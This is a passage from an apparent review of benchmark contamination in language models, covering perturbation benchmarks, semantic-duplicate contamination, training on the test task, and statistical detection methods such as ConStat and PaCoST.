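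The researchers attribute the newly wrong answers to the misleading example. But models also change their answers between attempts, as o1-mini and Claude did in the repeated trials, and unstable answers alone would produce equal changes in both directions. Without a second run of the same prompt, we can't tell how many of the 24 losses the example caused.

Another comparison suggests that seeing the original solution does not mislead models much. The researchers compared using the original problem and its solution as the example with using a random solved problem from the same subject. On the hard versions, 14 of the 15 models did better with the original solution, so its useful content evidently outweighed any tendency to mislead.

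### Changed conditions in easy problems

A better way to meet the objection about difficulty is to change the method without making the problem harder. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Recitation over Reasoning* with RoR-Bench, a Chinese benchmark of 158 pairs of text problems and 57 pairs of image problems, mostly at primary-school level. In one original problem, two cars start 300 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h, so they meet after 300/130 hours, or about 2.3 hours. In the changed version they drive away from each other, so they never meet and no calculation is needed.

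Seventeen annotators collected the original problems from the internet, mostly from brain-teaser blogs and children's puzzle sets, and changed as few words as they could. The instructions said that each changed problem must need a completely different method of solution, and that changing only the numbers was not enough. At least one of six moderators then checked each pair. The table shows scores on the text problems, averaged over five attempts and judged by GPT-4o.

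| Model | Original | Changed | Changed, with an instruction to read literally |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5 | 22.7 | 26.3 |
| o1 | 86.1 | 29.9 | 41.0 |
| o3-mini (high) | 86.0 | 24.9 | 31.0 |
| GPT-4.5 | 80.9 | 26.6 | 37.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3 | 26.8 | 35.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 35.3 | 13.2 | 13.5 |

Scores fell by 52 points on average. The annotators had chosen originals that leading models handle well, which probably widened the gap a little but cannot account for a drop this large. Greater difficulty is also unlikely to explain the drop when the new answer is as simple as "they will never meet".

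Models might instead have taken the changed condition for a typing error and answered the question they thought the user meant. To test this, the last column shows results with an extra instruction, which guaranteed that the problems were correct and told the models to follow their literal meaning. Scores on the changed problems rose (by 11 points for o1) but were still 47 points lower on average than on the originals. The instruction also made some models too literal. Gemini 2.0 Pro's accuracy on the unchanged problems fell from 81.9% to 44.4%.

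Another part of the fall comes from models treating every question as solvable. Of the 158 changed text problems, 32 have no solution, and o1 recognised this only 13.8% of the time. When the prompt included the instruction and one other unsolvable example, GPT-4.5's score on these problems rose from 13.1% to 58.1%, so it already had the ability to recognise many of them. DeepSeek-R1's score rose only from 3.1% to 11.3%. Unsolvable problems do not explain the whole fall, since o1 scored only about 34% on the other 126 changed problems.

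Many of the image problems use famous optical illusions, with a small change to the question. GPT-4.5 scored 91.2% on the originals and 17.9% on the changed versions, while Amazon's weaker Nova Pro went from 60.4% to 51.6%. A test that is only harder would not normally reverse the order of two models by this much. Yan and colleagues found that the OpenAI models were much more likely to begin by identifying the source of the image, which helps with the standard question but hurts when a detail has changed. If many of the questions have yes-or-no answers, Nova Pro's 51.6% could be close to guessing, but GPT-4.5's 17.9% would still be far below it.

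These results are good evidence that models reused familiar solutions, but weaker evidence that they cannot reason, because people also fall for brain-teasers that resemble a well-known puzzle. Showing leading models five other changed problems with solutions raised their scores by about 10 points on average, which suggests that they had not been reading as carefully as they could.

### Variants of Putnam problems

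In *Putnam-AXIOM*, Gulati, Miranda and colleagues (2025) used harder problems. They collected 522 from the William Lowell Putnam competition for university students and wrote programs that generate variants of 100 of them. The best model they tested, o1-preview, scored 41.9% on the originals and 19.6 percentage points lower on the variants. All 18 other models also did worse on the variants, and Gulati and colleagues conclude that the gaps suggest memorisation.

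But those variants keep the original method. In 63 of the 100, only the variable names and some of the phrasing change, so the answer stays the same and each variant is close to a paraphrase. The other 37 are symbolic variants with new constants.

Hao and colleagues separated these effects more carefully. They took all 1,051 Putnam problems from 1938 to 2024 and made five versions of each. Four only rename the variables, for example by calling a radius "qzxwvtnp" or giving a volume the misleading name "surfacearea". The fifth, a kernel rewrite, changes the mathematical setting and the answer but keeps the overall plan of the proof. It is more demanding than putting new numbers in a template, but it isn't a hard perturbation, because the original plan still works.

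| Model | Original | Lowest score on the four renamed versions | Kernel rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4 | 72.8 | 63.5 |
| Grok 4 | 60.1 | 55.2 | 45.5 |
| o3 | 51.5 | 46.8 | 38.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.5 | 21.4 | 13.8 |

All 18 models scored lower on the kernel rewrites, by an average of 10 points. Some rewrites are clearly harder than their originals. One 1938 problem asks for the best proportions of a buoy made of two cones, and the answer is a height-to-radius ratio of 2√5/5. With one cone instead of two, the same plan leads to a cubic equation whose solution is about 1.552.

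Hao and colleagues therefore had a language model compare the difficulty of the two versions in each pair, without showing it any test results or telling it which version was the original. It rated 537 pairs as equally difficult, 487 rewrites as harder and 27 as easier. On the 537 equal pairs, average accuracy fell by 3.4 points, from 21.5% to 18.1%. This fall is about a sixth of the original accuracy, compared with about a third on the full set.

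This is the most direct estimate of how much difficulty matters. It suggests that harder problems caused most, but not all, of the fall on the full set, because 17 of the 18 models still did worse on the pairs judged equally difficult. The model that judged difficulty may have missed some differences, so harder problems could also explain part of the remaining 3.4 points.

Hao and colleagues also gave four models the opening of an expert's solution to problems that the models had solved in the original version but failed in an altered one. This helped significantly when only the names had changed, but made no significant difference on kernel rewrites. The researchers interpret this as a failure to carry the plan into a new setting. Harder calculations later in the solution could also explain the result, since the opening stopped at the first equation.

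### Do stronger models resist changes better?

Shalyt, Elimelech and Kaminer (2025), in *ASyMOB*, tested algebra and calculus with no story or other wording to interpret. From 100 problems, such as integrals and limits, they generated a benchmark of 35,368. Some variants add symbols, such as turning eˣ into e^(Fx). Others add large numbers, or replace a symbol with a complicated expression that equals 1, such as sin²(−Ax) + cos²(Ax). All the variants are meant to be solvable with the original technique.

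| Solver, without code | Original problems | Whole benchmark | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 95% | 78.1% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95% | 78.5% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94% | 78.3% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 87% | 54.9% | 63% |
| GPT-4.1 | 79% | 48.9% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 16.8% | 42% |
| SymPy (algebra program) | 100% | 39.2% | 39% |

The three models in the first rows kept far more of their accuracy than the others, even accounting for their higher starting scores. Shalyt and colleagues suggest this may be a "regime shift" in robustness. With only three such models, the gap could also be the upper end of a smooth trend. The three were among the leading models of 2025, so the result is not direct evidence about later ones.

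SymPy, in the last row, is a conventional program that follows fixed rules for algebra and cannot have memorised a benchmark, yet it solved only 39.2% of the changed problems. Its perfect score on the originals is partly due to selection, because the researchers had used such programs to check them. Problems that are hard for SymPy also aren't always hard for a language model. Even so, these changes can lower the score of a solver that has no memory of the originals, so a fall in a language model's score is weak evidence that the model relied on memory.

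Shalyt and colleagues also measured how much knowing the original would help by putting the original question and its answer in the prompt for three models. On the easiest variants, where every added symbol is just the number 1, accuracy rose by 2, 27 and 43.5 points. On variants with three-digit numbers or three extra symbols, it rose by 2 to 7 points. Extensive changes therefore removed most of the benefit of having the old answer, whereas paraphrasing did not in the experiments by Singh and by Sun and colleagues.

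### "None of the other answers"

Few questions outside mathematics have a method of solution that an evaluator can change. *None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) instead changes how a model has to choose among multiple-choice options, by replacing the correct option with "None of the other answers", which becomes the correct choice. A program can do this to thousands of questions without an expert to write the new answer key.

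They tested models on 13,346 MMLU questions and on 950 questions from Spanish university entrance exams that had never been public. The table shows percentage accuracy on the English versions.

| Model | MMLU, original | MMLU, changed | Private exam, original | Private exam, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 89 | 65 | 92 | 77 |
| GPT-4o | 84 | 58 | 85 | 69 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86 | 40 | 87 | 53 |
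| Llama 3 70B | 78 | 30 | 75 | 41 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66 | 9 | 72 | 14 |

On average, models lost 57% of their accuracy on MMLU and 50% on the private exam. Sánchez Salido and colleagues see the difference as a sign of contamination, which is plausible, although the two tests also cover different subjects. But memorised test items cannot be the main cause of the losses, because models lost half their accuracy even on the private exam, whose questions they are very unlikely to have trained on.

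Much of the loss probably occurs because models avoid the new option, "none of the others". Guessing among four options would give 25%, but GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 9% on the changed MMLU questions. The researchers suggest that models learned from ordinary exams that this option is rarely correct. The task is also harder, because a model can no longer recognise a familiar right answer and has to reject every alternative.

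Passing the test does not prove reasoning either. Suppose a model has memorised that the answer to a question is carbon dioxide. If carbon dioxide is missing from the options, the model can choose "None of the other answers" without understanding the question.

### Has the gap closed?

The scores reported by Huang and colleagues and by Yan and colleagues come from models released by early 2025, so they cannot show whether current frontier models still do so much worse on hard perturbations.

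Hao and colleagues have since tested a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on a sample of 100 Putnam problems. Among the 76 pairs with usable results, it solved 56.6% of the originals and 32.9% of the kernel rewrites. It went from right to wrong on 24 pairs and from wrong to right on 6. Renaming variables lowered its score by 3.5 to 11.8 points. The gap had clearly not closed for this model, but the sample did not control for difficulty, and results from one model are weak evidence about the strongest systems of 2026. Hao and colleagues also cite a 2026 benchmark in which frontier models were largely resilient to 13 textual changes to competition problems, which suggests that changes of wording now matter less than changes to the mathematics.

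Even if models scored as well on the changed problems as on the originals in the older benchmarks, the result would be hard to interpret, because the changed problems are public and developers may have trained on them.

### Gains and costs

Unlike paraphrases and symbolic variants, a hard perturbation changes the method needed to solve the problem, so it can reveal that a model has memorised only the original procedure. The wrong answers also help show how the model went wrong.

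Changing the method of solution means someone has to work out a correct new answer key for every problem. Huang and colleagues needed twelve PhD students to produce 279 pairs, and with a set that small, a score of 78% has a margin of error of about 5 points either way. Hao and colleagues automatically generated 1,051 kernel rewrites in under three hours, with five model judges checking each one, but their process deliberately preserves the original plan.

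Hard perturbations also make the new score less comparable with the old one because, unlike valid paraphrases, they require different and usually harder mathematics than the original problems. To attribute a fall in score to reused solutions, an evaluator needs a third set of problems that are as hard as the perturbed ones but have no familiar original whose solution the model could reuse.

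## Can training on copies of some test items raise scores on the others?

The tests described so far measure whether accuracy falls after a change to an item that a model may have trained on, so they cannot detect an advantage that doesn't come from training on that item. A model may do well on a question it has never trained on because its training data contained many others of the same kind, including copies of other items from the same benchmark.

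Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how large this advantage can be. They trained models on copies of half of a benchmark, then tested them on both halves and on a different benchmark for the same skill, which served as a control. If scores rise on the unseen half but not on the control, they call the gain shallow generalisation.

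### Duplicates that are not paraphrases

Spiesberger and colleagues count a training example as a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve one is enough to solve the other, even if the two look completely different. For example, in one item from MBPP, a benchmark of short Python tasks, the task is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. In a training example, the task is to find the largest sum of any run of consecutive numbers in a list. Counting each 0 as 1 and each 1 as −1 turns the first problem into the second, so the same short program solves both.

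Spiesberger and colleagues had a language model sort the duplicates they found. Only 10% of those from CodeForces, a set of competition programming problems, and 19% of those from MBPP were ordinary paraphrases. The largest group, 63% for CodeForces and 43% for MBPP, had a different problem statement but the same algorithm, so paraphrasing one problem would not produce the other.

This definition is so broad that the word "contamination" is debatable. The method for finding the largest sum is standard, and a student who learned it in one exercise and recognised it in another would normally get credit for understanding it. The definition is still useful for deciding whether a test item is new to a model, because an item whose solution is in the training data is new only in a weak sense.

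### How common are they?

The search used Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish its training data. It covered a 1% sample of the text for the main training run and all the data for the later stages, about 260 gigabytes in total, and had three steps:

1. A program computes an embedding for every training text and benchmark item. For two embeddings *a* and *b*, the cosine similarity is (*a* · *b*) ÷ (|*a*| × |*b*|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction.
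2. For each benchmark item and each of five training datasets, the researchers keep the 0.1% of texts with the highest similarity and take 100 of these, either the closest or a random sample.
3. Gemini 3 Flash judges whether each pair is a semantic duplicate, and Gemini 3 Pro checks the pairs it accepts.

Every MBPP item had at least one semantic duplicate among its closest matches, and so did 75.9% of CodeForces items. Checking only the closest match would have reduced the CodeForces figure to 28.4%, so the result depends heavily on how many matches are checked.

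Spiesberger and colleagues labelled 190 pairs by hand to check the first judge. It recognised at least 96% of the pairs that posed the same task, but missed more of the pairs in which the test item was a special case of the training item (30.4% on CodeForces and 16.5% on MBPP). It wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the pairs in any category of non-duplicates. The researchers conclude that their figures are lower bounds.

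That conclusion is less certain than it seems, because the judge examines 100 candidates for every item, so even a low error rate can produce false positives. On MBPP, it accepted 4.5% of unrelated pairs as duplicates. If these errors are independent, an item with no duplicates would have a 99% chance of at least one false positive (1 − 0.955¹⁰⁰). This hardly matters for MBPP, since about 40% of the sampled matches were duplicates, far more than errors could produce.

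The CodeForces figure is less reliable. The second check should have removed many errors, but it only required the training problem to give significant insight into a major part of the test problem, not to be enough to solve it.

Standard filters caught very few of the duplicates. The best single method, the search for matching 50-character strings that OpenAI used for GPT-4, removed 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.3% of the MBPP pairs. All the methods together removed 10.9% and 0.6%. The rates were low partly because Olmo 3's developers had already filtered the data for matching text, leaving the pairs that such filters miss.

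Some developers now look for similar meaning as well. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a check that combines exact matching, a search for near-duplicates and an assessment of meaning. It covered 1,535 training tasks and 3,251 benchmark items, or about 5 million possible pairs. In the Olmo 3 search, there were about 350 million texts to compare with a single benchmark item, so applying the same check to a full training set would take far more work.

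### Training on half of a benchmark

Spiesberger and colleagues then tested what such duplicates do to scores. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct on copies of half of each benchmark, with step-by-step solutions by the much stronger Claude Opus 4.5. They used three benchmarks:

- MuSR: 250 murder mysteries with two suspects each. A program had built every story from a tree of facts. For the duplicates, a language model wrote new stories from the same trees, or from trees with changes that did not affect the solution.
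- ZebraLogic: 1,000 logic puzzles. The duplicates had reworded text, shuffled clues or new categories, such as shapes instead of colours.
- MBPP: The duplicates were rewordings of the tasks and different Python programs that solved them.

The control for MuSR was True Detective, another set of mysteries. The control for ZebraLogic was the science test ARC-Challenge, and the control for MBPP was HumanEval. The table shows accuracy in percent, with one starting score for both halves.

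| Benchmark and training items | Copied half | Unseen half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, before training | 66.0 | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| MuSR, exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR, new story from the same facts | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
| MuSR, new story, innocent suspect's facts changed | 87.5 | 87.9 | 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic, before training | 36.9 | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
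| ZebraLogic, reworded | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| ZebraLogic, all three changes | 28.0 | 28.4 | 50.4 |
| MBPP, before training | 46.4 | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| MBPP, exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| MBPP, semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

On MuSR, training on copies of half the mysteries raised accuracy by about 20 points on both halves, whether the copies were exact or not. Memory of particular items can't explain the gain on the unseen half, since the model had trained on no version of those mysteries, only on copies of 125 others of the same kind. Training on newly generated mysteries that duplicate nothing in the benchmark might have helped just as much.

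Spiesberger and colleagues also trained the model on the non-duplicates in Olmo 3's data that were most similar to MuSR. Accuracy barely changed, and they conclude that similarity of topic is not enough to raise scores. But the highest similarity to any MuSR item was only about 0.4, so the comparison rules out a benefit from loosely related text, but not from different mysteries in the same style.

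The solutions by Claude Opus 4.5 probably account for part of the gain. Opus scores 91.6% on MuSR, and GPT-4.1 mini scores 84.0%. The trained model reached 86% to 87% with solutions written by Opus, but about 82% with solutions written by GPT-4.1 mini. The trained model's accuracy seems to depend on how well its teacher solves such mysteries. It may have learned a format for its answers, a routine for comparing two suspects, or some real skill at weighing evidence.

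True Detective is a weak control, because an unchanged score on it would do little to rule out a real improvement in skill. Olmo 3 scored 28% on it and guessing gives about 24%, so the model could have improved considerably at easier mysteries without scoring any higher on True Detective.

On ZebraLogic, by contrast, semantic duplicates barely helped, and combining all three changes lowered accuracy by more than 8 points on both halves. Spiesberger and colleagues tentatively suggest that the changes also altered the teacher's reasoning and made the training too different from the test. Many of the "unseen" puzzles were not new to Olmo 3, which had already trained on exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, an error its developers have since fixed. Science questions are also a poor control for logic puzzles.

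On MBPP, exact copies produced the usual pattern of memorisation, with a large gain on the copied half and almost none on the other. Semantic duplicates raised scores on both halves, but they raised the control score even more, from 55.3% to 67.0%, which counts against interpreting the gains as purely shallow. If the scores are treated as independent, the control's gain is about 2.2 standard errors, compared with 1.5 for the gain on unseen MBPP items. Five different solutions to each task, with comments explaining the code, may have taught the model something about Python in general.

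Alternatively, HumanEval may be too similar to MBPP to be a separate test, since both consist of short Python tasks. A control has to require the same skill as the benchmark but differ enough that practising the format of one doesn't help with the other. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting, alongside each benchmark, a control from the same field on which the model scores well above chance. None of their three controls clearly meets all of these conditions.

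### The effect at a natural rate

Half of a benchmark is a far larger dose than a model would normally get, so Spiesberger and colleagues estimated a realistic one. On MBPP, about 40% of the most similar 0.1% of texts were semantic duplicates:

0.4 × 0.001 = 0.0004

The researchers applied a rate of four duplicates of any given test item per 10,000 training examples to MuSR, which had no natural duplicates in the Olmo 3 data they searched. They wrote four reworded duplicates for each of 125 items and put these 500 examples into a training set of 10,000. For comparison, they trained a clean model on 10,000 ordinary examples and a third model on a set with exact copies of the 125 items instead of reworded ones.

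The table shows each contaminated model's lead over the clean one, in percentage points, after ten passes through the data. The last column subtracts the gain on unseen items from the gain on copied items. This difference is a rough estimate of how much the model gained from remembering particular items rather than from practice.

| Model and type of copy | Copied half | Unseen half | Difference |
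|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, semantic duplicates | 16.9 | 11.4 | 5.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B, exact copies | 23.0 | 0.2 | 22.8 |
| Qwen3 8B, semantic duplicates | 13.2 | 9.9 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3 8B, exact copies | 38.8 | 6.6 | 32.2 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, semantic duplicates | 15.3 | 11.4 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, exact copies | 37.7 | 11.7 | 26.0 |

Training on semantic duplicates of some test items raised scores on the unseen items by 10 to 11 points in all three models. Most of the benefit of semantic duplicates came from practice, whereas exact copies helped mostly through memory. After training on exact copies, both Qwen models scored almost perfectly on those items, but their scores on the unseen half were about the same as after training on semantic duplicates.

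The result for Olmo 3 is the weakest. After five passes, its clean and contaminated versions were level on unseen items, and part of the later gap came from a fall in the clean model's accuracy from 57.4% to 51.0%. All three models started at 50% to 55%, close to guessing between two suspects, so some of their progress may have come from learning how to approach such questions. However, the contaminated Qwen3 model also improved modestly on True Detective, which again suggests that the gain was not entirely shallow.

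The rate may also be less "natural" than it sounds. It is per test item, and because all 125 items had duplicates, murder mysteries made up 5% of the training set. The rate also comes from beginners' programming tasks, which are probably much more common online than most test questions. Spiesberger and colleagues found only a few duplicates for the average CodeForces problem.

Even for MBPP, the rate is hard to reconcile with another figure in the paper. Applied to 350 million texts, it implies about 140,000 duplicates per item, but the figure given in an appendix is tens to one hundred across the entire dataset. The lower figure may count only pairs that the judge examined. If it is the true total, the natural rate is more than 1,000 times lower than the rate assumed in the experiment. The experiment is better evidence of how a modest amount of practice can affect scores than of how inflated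 current scores are.

### Training on the test task

Practice on the kind of task a test uses can raise scores even if the training data contain no copies of the test items. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) uses the phrase "training on the test task" for any use of knowledge about a test's tasks during training. For example, a developer might add question-and-answer text to the training data or choose the data mixture that gives the best benchmark scores.

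They compared 56 models from before and after November 2023, around when developers began to report such practices. To allow for newer models' larger training runs, they fitted this equation:

*A* = α × max(0, log *C* − *c*) + θ × *N* + *r*

*A* is a model's accuracy, *C* is the computation used to train it, *c* is the point at which accuracy rises above chance, and *r* is the accuracy of guessing. α measures how quickly accuracy rises with computation. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at the same amount of computation. This advantage was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

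Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then gave every model the same additional training, on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage disappeared because the older models improved a great deal and the newer ones much less, as if the newer ones had already had similar training.

A further test helps to distinguish the effect of practice from that of memorising items. ARC and HellaSwag normally score a model on the probability it assigns to each possible answer, without listing the options. Newer models had no significant advantage in that format, but they had a large one when the researchers presented the same questions as multiple choice. On MMLU, the newer models' advantage vanished when the researchers removed the list of options. Memorised questions and answers should help in either format, so the newer models were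 probably better at answering multiple-choice questions, not more familiar with these particular ones.

The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because working through 600,000 problems may teach mathematics as well as the format of the test. If so, the older models caught up partly by getting better at mathematics. Equal scores after equal training show that practice accounts for the earlier gap between the models, but they don't show that the practice taught only the format.

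Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, reduced this problem by teaching the model far less. Their method first rewards a model for solving a single example with a known answer. It then trains the model on the benchmark's questions without their answers, rewarding it when its answer matches the most common answer among its own attempts. One solved example cannot teach much mathematics, so any large improvement should come mostly from abilities the model already had.

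In published results, versions of Qwen2.5-Math 7B given extra reasoning training scored an average of 27 points higher than the base model. The gap almost vanished after Wang and Heckel applied their method to all of these models. They also trained on half of a benchmark and tested on the other half, and accuracy was nearly the same on both, much as on MuSR. Only models trained on solutions from a strong teacher, DeepSeek-R1, kept a consistent advantage over the base model. Some of what Olmo 3 learned from Claude Opus 4.5 may therefore also have been real skill.

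Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, recommend giving every model the same training before a test as a default part of benchmarking. They trained 61 models in the same way for each of 24 benchmarks, and found that model rankings then agreed much more closely across benchmarks. The method needs access to the models' weights or a training service, and it measures what a model could do after such training. Zhang and colleagues accept that testing models as they are remains useful for judging whether they are ready to deploy.

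### Is broad practice good enough?

If training covers most of the tasks that people want done, it may not matter whether a model can handle unfamiliar ones. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues regard training on the test task as acceptable, or at least unavoidable. They compare it to training at altitude, which gave runners an advantage at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The organisers did not ban such training, and other athletes took it up.

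Some researchers openly try to make training data more like the test. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that ranks web documents by their similarity to benchmark examples and uses the ranking to select training data.

Spiesberger and colleagues call the objection valid. They reply that developers who take this approach should say that they no longer keep training and test data strictly separate, and that even excellent coverage of familiar tasks may not be equivalent in practice to handling unfamiliar ones.

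How much this matters depends on what the benchmark is for. Someone who wants a model to write short Python functions can be satisfied with one that has practised thousands of them, because the MBPP tasks are close to that work. MuSR's computer-generated murder mysteries are useful only as a sign of wider reasoning ability, and a gain from practising them makes the score a weaker sign of that ability, even if the model has become better at solving them.

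### Consequences for paraphrase tests

Rewording MuSR would not reveal this kind of gain. Suppose a model would score 60% without practice, and practice on similar mysteries adds 10 points. It scores 70% on the original items and, if it copes well with new wording, 70% on the paraphrases. Evaluators would usually infer from the lack of a gap that the model generalises. The same model would still perform at its old level on a good control benchmark that the practice does not help with.

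Training on copies of some test items can raise scores on the others, so keeping the paraphrased items secret does not prevent the gain. Changing names and numbers may not prevent it either. The unseen half of MuSR had different stories, facts and suspects from the mysteries used in training, a much greater change than any paraphrase makes, and the models' scores on it still rose.

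## How can a study separate memorisation from sensitivity to wording?

To separate memorisation from sensitivity to wording, an evaluator needs to know how much accuracy would drop on the reworded items if the model had memorised none of the originals.

### The missing comparison

Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, write the problem as a sum:

Fall in accuracy = effect of exposure + ordinary effect of rewording

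The difference between a model's scores on original and paraphrased items combines the effects of memorisation and sensitivity to wording. To estimate the effect of wording alone, the evaluator must either test a clean model, which has not seen the items in training, on the same originals and paraphrases, or test the same model on items that have never been public and on paraphrases of them written in the same way.

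The ordinary effect of paraphrasing can be large. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, examined results on HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short text. Versions of Llama 2 with no extra training on the test scored about 21 points lower on its paraphrases. Scores fell by as much in models deliberately trained on the test, so the paraphrases were harder for both groups.

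### A worked example

Suppose a suspect model scores 88% on 1,000 original items and 82% on their paraphrases. A clean reference model scores 80% and 76% on the same two tests.

Extra fall = (88 − 82) − (80 − 76) = 2 points

The clean model had no memorised answers but still lost 4 points, so only 2 of the 6 points the suspect model lost can be evidence of memorisation. Whether those 2 points are more than chance depends on the flip rate, the share of individual answers that change. Suppose it is 12% for both models, about the rate Faghih and colleagues found for GPT-3.5 on GSM8K.

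1. Score each item 1 if the answer goes from right to wrong, −1 if it goes from wrong to right, and 0 otherwise. The average of these scores is the fall in accuracy.
2. The variance of the scores is the flip rate minus the square of the fall. This is 0.12 − 0.06² = 0.116 for the suspect and 0.12 − 0.04² = 0.118 for the clean model. Both are close enough to 0.12 to use that figure.
3. The standard error of each fall is √(0.12 ÷ 1,000) = 0.011, or 1.1 points.
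4. If the two models' errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(0.12 ÷ 1,000 + 0.12 ÷ 1,000) = 0.0155, or about 1.5 points.
5. The difference of 2 points is about 1.3 standard errors, short of the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level. The 95% interval runs from −1 to 5 points.

To detect a true difference with 80% power, a study needs it to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors, a rule that Xiao and Cheng also use. The number of items is then:

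*N* = 2.8² × (0.12 + 0.12) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 4,700

GSM8K's test set has only 1,319 items, and repeated answers to the same item are not independent evidence. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) therefore limits its sample sizes to the number of independent groups of items.

Both models may fail a rewording that is confusing or faulty, so the assumption that their errors are independent may not hold. If this gives their changes a correlation of 0.3, about 3,300 items would be enough, provided the researcher subtracts one model's change from the other's on each item. A mixed-effects analysis can also account for this shared difficulty.

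The two models in the example also started from different scores, so they had different numbers of right answers to lose. Adding more items would not fix this weakness.

| Model | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect | 90 of 880 (10.2%) | 30 of 120 (25%) |
| Clean reference | 80 of 800 (10.0%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |

If the suspect model had changed its answers at the clean model's rates, it would have lost 88 right answers and corrected 24 wrong ones, and its score would have fallen by 6.4 points. Its score actually fell by 6 points, so its higher starting score could explain the whole difference between the two models' falls. The evaluator should therefore use either a reference model about as accurate as the suspect, or enough reference models to estimate the normal fall at each level of accuracy.

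### ConStat: many reference models

Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, took the approach with many models. Their method has five steps:

1. Choose a comparison test. It can consist of paraphrases of the benchmark, new items that a language model writes in the same style, or a different benchmark for the same skill.
2. Run about 20 reference models on both the benchmark and the comparison test, and add an imaginary model that guesses.
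3. Sort the reference scores on each test separately. Pair the lowest with the lowest, the next with the next and so on, then fit a smooth curve through the pairs.
4. Use the curve to predict the suspect's benchmark score from its score on the comparison test. The actual score minus the prediction is the estimated inflation.
5. Repeat the calculation on random resamples of the models and items to obtain a p-value.

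In one illustration, a model scores 72% on the benchmark and 60% on the comparison test, a raw gap of 12 points. The reference models scored much lower on the benchmark than on the comparison test, so the curve predicts a benchmark score of 37% for this model, and the estimated inflation is 35 points. Dekoninck and colleagues use "contamination" for any such excess, whether or not the test items were in the training data.

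The ConStat study validated its method on 61 usable models. Each was a version of Llama 2 7B or the smaller Phi-2 trained on half of one of four benchmarks, with varied training settings. With paraphrases as the comparison test, ConStat detected 41 of the 46 models trained on original items (89.1%). With newly written items, it detected 60 of all 61 (98.4%). The best rival methods reached 84.8% and 70.5% respectively, even though they had been tuned on items known to be clean.

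The table shows five of the models trained on GSM8K. The measured inflation is how many percentage points higher the model scores on the half it trained on than on the other half.

| Model and training items | Measured inflation | Estimate from paraphrases | Estimate from new items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, originals | 79.4 | 40.4 | 82.8 |
| Llama 2, originals, one pass | 7.9 | 5.4 | 11.9 |
| Llama 2, rephrased items | 50.4 | −6.8 | 55.7 |
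| Phi-2, originals | 36.0 | 15.0 | 41.5 |
| Phi-2, rephrased items | 20.0 | −4.1 | 22.3 |

The paraphrase comparison missed between a third and more than half of the inflation in the models trained on the original items, and all of it in the models trained on rephrased items. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the paraphrases for both training and testing, under different instructions, so the test paraphrases may have been closer than the original items to the rephrased items used in training.

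The estimates from new items are all slightly too high, possibly because training on half of GSM8K also raised scores on the other half. Spiesberger and colleagues found this effect on other benchmarks. The measured inflation excludes that gain, but a comparison with differently written items may include some of it.

### PaCoST: confidence instead of accuracy

Zhang, Lin and Wan (2024), in *PaCoST*, compare how confident a model is in its answers to the original and reworded questions. The method has three steps:

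1. A language model, normally Llama 2 7B, rewords each question.
2. The suspect answers both versions. It then receives each question again with its own answer and judges whether the answer is correct. The probability it assigns to "Yes" is its confidence.
3. A paired t-test checks whether confidence is higher on the originals.

If *d* is the average difference in confidence, *s* its standard deviation and *n* the number of questions, the test statistic is:

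*t* = *d* ÷ (*s* ÷ √*n*)

The researchers count a benchmark as contaminated for a model if p is below 0.05. They validated the method on WMDP, a set of biology, chemistry and computer security questions that appeared after both models they tested. They trained each model on 1,000 of the biology questions and kept 400 others as clean items. The table shows the p-values.

| Model | Trained questions | Untrained questions |
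|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, after training | 0.00000006 | 0.92 |
| Mistral 7B, after training | 0.0002 | 0.75 |
| Llama 2 7B, before training | 0.12 | 0.92 |
| Mistral 7B, before training | 0.46 | 0.72 |

This design includes both of the comparisons that are missing when a study measures only one model's drop in score. Clean models showed no significant difference on any of the questions, and the trained models showed none on the clean items. In further tests, the conclusions held with samples of only 100 questions. For Llama 2, they also held across five random seeds and with Mistral as the paraphraser.

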